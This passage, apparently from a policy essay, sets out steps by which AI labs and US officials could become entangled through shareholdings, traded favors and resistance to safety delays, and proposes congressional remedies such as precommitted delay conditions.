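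3. Officials acquire a stake in the labs' success. Some own shares or hope for jobs, and the Treasury takes a cut of certain chip sales. Relatives can have a stake too. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in an investment firm that backs Reflection AI, one of the companies with a classified network agreement, the Bulletin reports. Stricter rules on shareholdings could cover unpaid advisers and close family as well as senior officials, but no such rule would end the government's interest in a rising stock market.

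4. The members trade favors. A chip maker that wants export licenses supports a lab that wants fewer state laws, and both support the Pentagon's request for more money. Congress could vote on each of these separately and give every exemption an end date, so that its supporters would have to defend it again on its merits.

5. Someone proposes a particular restraint, such as delaying a model that failed a safety test or signing an agreement with China. Every member can now name something it would lose, and the officials who judge the danger work with the people who would have to stop. Congress could reduce this problem by fixing the conditions for a delay in advance, before anyone knows whose model will fail. It closed military bases in a similar way, by agreeing on a procedure before it saw the list.

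Parts of the first three steps have already happened, but the Pentagon has shown that it can replace a lab within months. The trading of favors is much less advanced because the companies disagree about exports and regulation. The last step also looks different from the Cold War cases so far, because several labs' leaders say they want limits and the White House does not.

A formal alliance might make the labs more cautious or less. A lab with a guaranteed place in a national project could be more cautious because it would no longer fear that a competitor would overtake it during a pause. But its government partner would have promised the public a victory over China. A president could stop a single project with one order, more easily than he could persuade five competing companies to slow down, but no independent American lab would be left to refuse if he wanted to go faster.
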